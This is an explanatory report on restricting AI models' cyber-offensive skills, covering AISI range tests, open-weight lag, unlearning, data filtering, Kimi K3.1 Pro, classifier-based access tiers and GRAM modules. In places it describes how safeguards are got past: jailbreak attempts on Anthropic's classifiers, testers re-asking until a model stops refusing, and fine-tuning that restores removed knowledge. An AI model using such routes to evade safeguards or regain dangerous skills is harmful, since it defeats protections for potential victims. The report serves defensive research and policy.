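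AISI qualifies the result. A mistake in the range's router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opportunity and still failed, which suggests that the mistake doesn't explain the whole improvement. AISI had also switched off one of Windows's defences because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent patches. All the models ran without their safeguards, so the results show what an approved user or someone who stole the weights could do, not what the public can do.

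### How much a model helps a person

The model works alone in all of these tests, so they don't measure uplift directly. To measure it directly, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without the model, or give each person matched tasks under both conditions. They need separate results for novices and professionals, because a model might let novices do something they couldn't do before while only saving professionals time.

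In 2024, Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 405B helped people carry out cyberattacks. The 62 volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, tried one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with both the internet and the model. The model made no significant difference to how much of the attack they completed. The fixed order was a weakness, since practice on the first challenge could have helped with the second. Results from a 2024 model are also weak evidence about models that can take over a hardened network unaided.

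AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models would help a human attacker, but tests of models working alone give a rough minimum for what an attacker could achieve with them. If GPT-6.2 Astra can complete an attack by itself, a novice who can start the software, get past the safeguards and reach the target's network could do at least as well. A professional might do better by steering the model away from dead ends. Zorz reports that AISI expects human guidance, larger budgets or better supporting software to improve the results.

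The minimum is less useful for defence. A model that patches 90% of the flaws in a benchmark could save a maintainer days of work, or it could produce plausible patches that take as long to review as to write. Finding out would require a trial that compares similar teams with and without the model and counts how many flaws each team repairs properly in the same time. Such a trial would come close to measuring *v*, the value of serving a defender. Without such trials, a developer has better evidence about the harm a model could do than about the benefit of giving it to a particular hospital or software maker.

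### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Restricting a model keeps a skill from attackers only while they can't get it elsewhere. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases this estimate on the Cyber ECI, an index that combines results from cybersecurity tests into a single score.

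The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, scored 157 and 162. GLM-5.3 therefore matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

AISI's own tests gave a similar result. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One set of tests has 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.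 CAISI also found the two models' cyber capabilities similar. The gap was longer on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

4o4-ai, which mirrors an AI newsletter, describes a study that rated attack tasks by how long they take human professionals. The study found that GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind. Different methods thus give a gap of roughly half a year, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held since July. But matching models by average score can hide a longer gap in a particular skill. In May, Lee and Brumley reported 18 full exploits by Mythos Preview, and in July Kimi K3 still had none.

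The gap also seems longer in cybersecurity than elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of four months for general ability in May 2026. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's safeguards may explain the difference. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 could have learned programming from those outputs without learning much about exploitation. Safeguards would then slow rival developers as well as attackers, and so help preserve the lead that makes an access programme worthwhile. This explanation is speculative, and Moonshot may instead have trained its model less on security tasks.

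#### What the lag means for an access programme

In June 2026, Uren endorsed the view, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it is no longer possible to reserve powerful offensive capabilities for well-meaning users. That is probably true of any one model after about half a year. But a developer that keeps releasing better models can keep its approved users about half a year ahead of people who rely on open weights, as long as the gap lasts. Whether this helps depends on how much defenders repair in the meantime. If the lead is 28 weeks, a defender who waits seven weeks for approval loses a quarter of it.

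The screening example shows how the best policy for a single model could change over time if an attacker with the model does 1,000v of harm and defenders have no substitute of their own. When the developer releases the model, no attacker has a substitute, so *q* is zero and removal is better than broad vetting, because the harm exceeds 891v. Once about 11% of attackers have an equally good substitute, the net harm falls below 891v and vetting is better. Once about 99% have one, it falls below 11v, and admitting everyone is at least as good as vetting.

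If each attacker causes only 100v of harm, vetting is the best of the three options from the start and stops being worthwhile once 89% of attackers have a substitute. A developer should therefore expect to loosen its rules, starting with those for the least dangerous skills, as open-weight models catch up.

Not every attacker will be able to use a substitute as soon as it is published, because they need suitable computers or a service that runs the model, as well as software for managing long attacks. Cost is a small obstacle. By AISI's estimates, a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused one of the short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight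 models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

### What the tests leave out

Neither range had people watching for intruders or responding to them. "The Last Ones" did not penalise models for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy's machines ran only automated protection. This matters a lot for a model that succeeds only occasionally. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, and its attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert staff, who could then block further attempts, but many small organisations have nobody watching at night.

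Zero Energy also differs from a typical company in that it is small, has no real users and doesn't depend on cloud services. AISI left out the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in real organisations. An intruder in a real network would face more distractions but also find more weak points, so it isn't clear whether the test overstates or understates how dangerous models are.

Patching benchmarks end when the patch works, but users remain vulnerable until they install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could exploit this delay in Firefox, whose fixes appear in public source code before the finished update reaches users. They had GLM-5.3 study the fixes, and it produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. The exploits would have required only one click from the victim.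 Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Three months earlier, Kimi K3 had not fully exploited any of the V8 flaws. The two tests used different browsers and conditions, so they don't measure the same skill, but by October an open-weight model could complete some browser exploits. Browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but a better patch-writing model won't help much if testing and release schedules cause the delay.

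The tests also don't measure motive, because researchers tell the model what to attack. Outside the tests, somebody has to want the attack and expect to profit from it. Many criminals manage with stolen passwords and fraudulent emails, and a full exploit of Chrome may be worth more to a spyware company or an intelligence service than to them. A model that makes such an exploit ten times cheaper could attract new attackers, or it could mostly save money for those who already buy them. The harm per attacker would be very different in these two cases, even if the benchmark scores were the same.

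## Experiments in removing security knowledge

A developer that wants to remove a model's security skills has to know which stages of training they come from. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. In *mid-training*, it continues with a smaller selection of better or more specialised text. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. The developer can filter the text in the first two stages, leave security tasks out of the third, or try unlearning once the model is finished.

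The screening example assumed that removal either works perfectly or leaves attackers with a tenth of their ability. Experiments give a better idea of what removal achieves, though two of the most detailed concern biology and medicine.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is attractive because the developer doesn't have to train a new model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method called RMU and a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself. RMU trains the model further so that text on an unwanted subject produces a random pattern of activity inside it, while other text produces the same pattern as before. The unlearned models did little better than guessing on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and kept nearly all of their general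 knowledge.

Later work found that most of the erased knowledge was still in the models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the erased facts, then tested them on other erased facts that they couldn't have worked out from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, though the retraining shouldn't have helped if the information was gone.

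Further training of this kind, on a fairly small set of examples, is called *fine-tuning*. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer had consistently undone earlier attempts to make models resist tampering. The paper also tested *circuit breaking*, a related method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective, so a company that adapts a model protected this way to its own documents could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

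### Filtering documents

Filtering avoids this problem if the model never learns the material. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed without further review. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a later stage similar to mid-training. Using the classifier in that later stage cut the share removed there to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

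The filtered models knew much less about biological threats. On a version of the WMDP questions that made them judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking suppressed somewhat more of this knowledge than filtering did. The researchers found no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text on the filtered subjects. This took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the material, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the earlier protections.

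Ten thousand training steps isn't much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good material to train on. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous biological information might be much harder to assemble.

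The filter had a more basic weakness, which was that the models could still understand text they were given. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help to read it. That is a fair point about facts, but less so about long tasks, where a person may also want the model to do the work.

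Teaching the models false information about biological threats didn't help either. The researchers had hoped it would keep the models ignorant for longer, but models trained on the false documents often scored higher than models trained on filtered data alone. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If an article about indoor farming contains one sentence on food poisoning, the filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, which is a useful test because the two subjects are closely related.

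A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version of the method, the model could read the marked tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced them with a blank placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect changed with size.

Replacing the tokens worked best, and it worked better in larger models. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. On two medical exams, models trained on filtered data scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but didn't affect their knowledge of the other sciences or the humanities.

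Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text the largest models needed to match an unfiltered one. Models trained with token replacement needed 13 times as much as models unlearned with RMU, but models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the papers used different models, compared filtering against different methods, and measured different things (answers to questions in one, prediction of text in the other). But a developer shouldn't count on document filtering being ten times as hard to reverse as unlearning.

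Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

Filtering may also become less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few that it finds with a search tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so applying these results to the models that developers now release requires a large extrapolation.

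### Whether security behaves like biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests, and other researchers' experiments with filtering toxic text support this. Security knowledge seems to fall in between. Some of it is specialised facts, such as how a particular program arranges its memory. Much of the rest is skill in reading code, guessing where it fails and testing the guess. A model can learn that skill from ordinary programming.

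Security text is also harder to separate from other technical writing. A page on checking input length teaches programmers how to avoid a flaw, but attackers can use it to learn what flaw to look for. Words such as "injection", "overflow" and "payload" are common in harmless technical documents, so a word list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would flag a lot of ordinary programming material. Even in biology, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged in the later training stage.

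The finding about supplied text is more worrying for security than for biology. Someone looking for a flaw normally gives the model the source code, and sometimes the patch as well, as in ExploitBench. A filtered model may lack information about a particular flaw, but it can still analyze that code.

A third difference is how hard it is to restore the skill. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to find good training material. In biology, somebody has to check that material and perhaps run an experiment, whereas a program can check whether a security exploit worked, and published flaws provide many exercises. An attacker with enough computing power could therefore use reinforcement learning to restore the skill without collecting any expert text.

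Filtering could still work for the most advanced skills. Few documents explain how to escape V8's sandbox, and defenders can often manage without that knowledge, so removing only such documents could hinder attackers more than defenders. But a model that can work out new attacks from general knowledge would lose little, and filtering out the general knowledge too would make the model useless for IT work.

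Rathi and Radford say that this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but they consider it safer than relying on protections added later. Like Roland and colleagues, they suggest pairing a filtered version with a complete one for closed models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that people use, provides evidence about security specifically. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Moonshot therefore didn't start again from filtered text, and whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still there.

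Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at writing exploits as this later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training text and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

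To measure the effect, the company trained another version the same way but without the removal, and gave both versions an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test. Its tasks reproduce real flaws in software including the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment, and prove this by retrieving a hidden string. It passes if any of three attempts succeeds, with no strict limit on time or on how much text it produces.

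The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The later training would thus have added about 57 percentage points, and the removal eliminated 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

Those figures may slightly understate the effect, because three attempts give a model a good chance of recovering from a failure. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, compared with about 13% for K3. This conversion is rough because real tasks vary in difficulty. Even so, an attacker willing to try several times would hardly notice the difference.

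**Why the skill survived.** Moonshot believes that better programming, better debugging and longer sequences of actions improve a model's hacking even without hacking practice. This is plausible because a programmer repairing a crash does most of the same things as a model exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel. The model has to find the faulty function, write a small program that reaches it, watch the program fail, inspect the memory and try again. The attacker's work becomes very different only towards the end, when the model has to use the failure to take control and get past the system's protections. Reinforcement learning on long programming tasks also teaches a model to keep going after an attempt fails, which helps with both kinds of work.

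Moonshot removed the mid-training text and the reinforcement learning tasks together, so its comparison doesn't show which of them mattered more. This would be useful to know because leaving out tasks is easy, while searching a huge collection of text for security material takes effort and risks removing useful programming examples.

**How strong the released model is.** Moonshot had prepared the tasks and supplied the vulnerable code and a hint, as Antipov notes, so an 81% score doesn't mean that the model can break into four out of five programs. K3's results help show how much the choice of test matters. It solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, each of which required running code, but achieved no full exploits when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on the 41 V8 flaws.

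AISI found that the released model still performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The result covers only the version that Moonshot released, so it measures the skill that remained, not how much the removal reduced it.

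Moonshot wasn't trying to make the model harmless. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the removal but now falls below it. If these figures are right, a small reduction was enough to keep Moonshot from giving attackers a better open model than DeepSeek had already given them, at least on this test.

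That argument depends on a test that Moonshot hasn't published, so other researchers can't check the scores or the ranking. The argument also assumes that the released model won't change, but an attacker can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face and train them further. The model would have to regain only 9.5 points to match the version that Moonshot chose not to release.

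Moonshot hasn't reported how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the model's security abilities, and finding out would require an experiment. The results on unlearning give some reason to expect it to take little, because the model kept what it had learned in pretraining. But the removal also left the model without practice in long security tasks, and an attacker would need considerable computing power to train such a large model on them.

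OpenAI ran this kind of experiment before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its "High" level of cyber capability, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Moonshot could run the same test on K3.1 Pro and report how quickly the score rises from 81.0% to 90.5%.

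### Anthropic's changes of course

Anthropic has also experimented with limiting cyber skills, but in models that it keeps on its own servers. It tried to reduce those skills while training Claude Opus 4.7, and gave Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 no specific cyber training. It later described Opus 5.5 as its most capable cyber model.

That last step has two plausible explanations. Anthropic may have decided to rely on safeguards and access tiers instead, or general improvements in coding may have raised the model's cyber skill anyway, as they did at Moonshot. The order of the releases is consistent with both. Either way, Anthropic didn't keep its main models permanently weak at security.

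Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5, from Anthropic's more restricted line of models, might suggest how leaving out cyber training affected Opus 5's abilities. The comparison would need to score finding flaws and exploiting them separately, because a model can learn to find mistakes from ordinary code review but gets little practice from that review in turning them into attacks. Leaving out cyber tasks might therefore reduce a model's ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to find them.

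Even separate scores wouldn't isolate the effect. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and a gap between them could come from their general ability, their size or the rest of their training. Safeguards could add to the gap if they block one model's answers but not the other's. Moonshot's comparison isolates the effect better because its two versions came from the same recipe. Anthropic could isolate it equally well by training two copies of one model, one with the cyber tasks and one without, and testing both with the safeguards switched off.

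### What removal costs defenders

Developers often check that removal leaves a model's general knowledge intact, but a security team also needs to know whether the model can still read a log, recognise a dangerous flaw and write a sound patch. In 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues found that RMU preserved their model's general knowledge of computer science but erased much of its introductory knowledge of computer security along with the dangerous material.

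Moonshot's 9.5 points are partly a loss for defenders too, since penetration testers also write exploits. The company says it kept the model's general coding ability, and the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5. That score is more reassuring for programmers than for defenders, whose work depends on knowledge that a general coding test may hardly measure.

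Removing security knowledge may do harm that is hard to notice. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave fluent but wrong answers to medical questions. One answer described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A security model with similar gaps might label a dangerous flaw harmless or suggest a patch that doesn't work. A busy administrator might prefer a refusal to such an answer. A coding model trained on little text about SQL injection might also write more code that is vulnerable to it, harming even people who never meant to do security work.

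Developers can teach a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject, but how well this works depends on how the training data was filtered. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's models with token replacement refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and refused ordinary questions no more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models could recognise medicine as a subject but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. If security works the same way, a filtered model may be unable to tell a request to analyse malware from a request to write it, and would have to refuse both or attempt both.

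The screening example shows why the cost to defenders matters so much. For an open release, it assumed 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers. Let *a* be the share of the attackers' net harm that removal prevents, and *d* the share of the defenders' benefit that it destroys. Publishing the weakened model is better than publishing the complete one when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it destroys:

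100a × net harm per attacker > 9,900dv

It is better than publishing nothing when the remaining benefit exceeds the remaining harm:

9,900(1 − d)v > 100(1 − a) × net harm per attacker

Both conditions have to hold, which leaves a range of harm in which a weakened open model is the best choice.

| Harm prevented (*a*) | Benefit lost (*d*) | A weakened release is best when net harm per attacker is |
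|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Never |
| 10% | 2% | Between 20v and 108v |
| 90% | 50% | Between 55v and 495v |
| 90% | 20% | Between 22v and 792v |

If removal hurts attackers and defenders equally, the range disappears. The developer should then publish the complete model when the net harm is below 99v, and publish nothing when it is above. Removal is worthwhile only if it hurts attackers more than defenders, and a low score on an exploit test isn't enough to show that.

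Moonshot's exploit score fell by about a tenth of its original value, which resembles the first two rows if harm falls in proportion to the score. Harm may fall by more or less than that. A model that fails at the last step of an attack could be much less dangerous and still useful for finding flaws, while one that only needs an extra attempt would be almost as dangerous as before.

A developer with two matched versions could estimate both shares by also giving them defensive tasks. Based on the wp2shell case, suitable tasks would include finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, judging how serious it is, repairing it without breaking the software, and writing a detection rule that still works after the attacker renames the files. If the weakened version does nearly as well as the other on these tasks but completes far fewer exploits, removal has limited offensive ability while largely preserving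 defensive ability. If its performance falls about as much on both, removal has only made the model worse overall.

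## Models whose security knowledge can be switched on for some users

A developer could combine removal with access tiers by serving a filtered model to the public and a complete one to verified users. This would protect the public version better than safeguards do, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The obstacle is the cost of training each version separately.

### Four ways to serve different users

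*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, distinguishes between controls on the training data, the learning process and the finished system. A developer that wants several versions of a model can apply controls at any of these levels.

Training separate models is the most thorough design. The developer filters the data differently for each group of users and trains each model from scratch. Five versions take five full training runs, and the developer has to keep all five models running even if hardly anybody uses some of them.

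*Model branching* is cheaper. The developer trains one base model on filtered data, then fine-tunes copies of it, each on one restricted subject. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, each copy has to run separately. A technique called LoRA avoids this by leaving the base model unchanged and training a small add-on for each subject, so many add-ons can share one base.

OpenAI's Cyber models are also branches, but their base is a complete model. OpenAI had already rated the ordinary GPT-5.4 "high" for cyber capability when it made GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026. GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. GPT-6 Cyber came out in November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6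 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. The public still uses the complete base model, so only safeguards keep its security skills from attackers.

Anthropic serves one model behind different classifiers. Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Approved defenders can use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a biology programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The newer pair also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos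 5.2* (2026).

Tiered access can open one subject and keep another closed, as Anthropic's biology programme does. This is a counterexample to Roland and colleagues' criticism that tiered access is too coarse because a user gets either every capability or a weaker model across the board. A more serious weakness is that all the knowledge stays in the public model, where a jailbreak could expose it. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely.

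Classifiers also interfere with harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

The remaining design is one model with removable parts. The developer trains the model once and steers what it learns about each restricted subject into a separate group of weights. The developer then removes those weights from the public version and keeps them in the version for verified users.

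| Design | Training cost of five versions | What the developer runs | Security knowledge in the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | Five full runs | Five models | What the filter missed or the model can infer |
| Branches from a filtered base | About one run | Five models, or one with add-ons | What the filter missed or the model can infer |
| Branches from a complete base (OpenAI's Cyber models) | One run plus fine-tuning | A model or add-on for each branch | Most of it, behind safeguards |
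| One model behind different classifiers (Claude Fable and Mythos) | One run plus the classifiers | One model and a fallback | All of it, behind safeguards |
| One model with removable parts | About one run | One somewhat larger model | What reached the general weights |

### Selective gradient masking

During training, a model predicts text, and an algorithm calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction. These changes are called *gradients*. Normally any text can change any weight, so knowledge of a subject spreads through the whole model and is hard to remove later. *Gradient routing* restricts which weights a particular text can change.

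Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced a form of it called *selective gradient masking* in December 2025. They used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Each layer of such a model has *attention heads*, which combine information from different words, and an *MLP*, which processes each word separately. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. They then trained the model under three rules:

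- Text labelled as biology passes through the whole model, but only the reserved weights change.
- Text confidently labelled as something else passes through with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They compared this masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. The method slightly reduced general performance, to that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power.

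The removal also withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Bringing the masked model back to the level of an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering. After unlearning with RMU, fine-tuning took only 13 million tokens to do this.

Mislabelled text is a problem for any filter, but it did much less harm with this method. In another experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a small bilingual model after deliberately leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Without its reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. The labelled text had already made the reserved weights good at Spanish, so the unlabelled text mostly changed those weights too. This effect, which Shilov and colleagues call *absorption*, would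 be valuable in security, where a classifier will miss a lot of relevant text.

### GRAM

Selective masking gives a developer two versions of a model from one training run. GRAM (*gradient-routed auxiliary modules*) extends this to several subjects, and the developer can switch on the model's knowledge of each one separately. AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic, and Roland and colleagues published it in July 2026.

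GRAM starts with an ordinary model, the *core*, and adds a small *auxiliary module* to every layer for each restricted subject. With four subjects, the output of the MLP part of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in)

Here h_in is the input, E₁ is the core's MLP, and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each *m* is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. If E₃ is the cybersecurity module and is the only module switched on, the formula reduces to E₁(h_in) + E₃(h_in). The four switches allow 16 versions of the model.

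The training data arrives in batches, each with a subject label. In the main experiment, training worked as follows:

1. For a batch of general text, the core makes the predictions and its weights change. In a fifth of these batches, one random module is also on, and its weights change too. This practice keeps the core's general performance steady whichever modules are on later.
2. For a batch of security text, the core and the cybersecurity module make the predictions together. The module's weights always change afterwards, but the core's change only half of the time. The other modules stay off and learn nothing.
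3. After training, the developer sets the switches for each user. With the cybersecurity module off, nothing it calculates enters any layer's output, so that version loses whatever only the module had learned.

The core learns from half of the security text because complete separation makes the model worse, even with its modules on. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler case in which the core never learns from that text. The developer has to choose between removing the knowledge more thoroughly for the public and giving verified users a better model.

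A module can also run at partial strength, with *m* anywhere between 0 and 1. The skill rises smoothly with *m*, while general performance stays the same. A developer could use this to give a middle tier of users a weaker version of the skill, but lowering *m* wouldn't separate finding flaws from exploiting them.

### How to read a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as *compute ratios*. They first record how an ordinary model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls during training on all the data. They then find the point at which the ordinary model had the same loss as the model they are testing:

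compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's loss ÷ training steps it needed to reach its own final loss

As an invented example, suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.75 on security text. A GRAM model with its cybersecurity module off has a loss of 2.89. The ordinary model reached that loss at step 12,000, so the compute ratio is 12,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.6. With the module off, the GRAM model predicts security text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

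This doesn't mean the GRAM model has 60% of the skill. Loss falls slowly late in training, and in this example the two losses differ by only about 5%. The ratio also doesn't show whether the model can write an exploit.

Even a perfect filter doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because general text teaches a model a lot about predicting any text. In a small experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed topics such as alien encounters from 26-million-parameter models, then fine-tuned the models briefly on the removed topics. The average compute ratios were:

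| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA add-ons on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering had nearly the same results, while fine-tuning almost completely undid the unlearning. On the same stories, letting the core always learn from restricted text, rather than never, raised the compute ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 on kept ones.

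### The experiment with a cybersecurity module

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and about 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and research papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, and a 49-million-parameter module.

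Roland and colleagues compared five versions, one with every module off and four with a single module on. On average, GRAM was about as good as data filtering at preserving general performance, keeping knowledge of the chosen subject and removing knowledge of the others. LoRA add-ons on a filtered base model did about as well. When several were on at once, GRAM's modules still worked well together, but the LoRA add-ons interfered with each other. A defender at a nuclear plant, for example, might need both the cybersecurity and nuclear modules.

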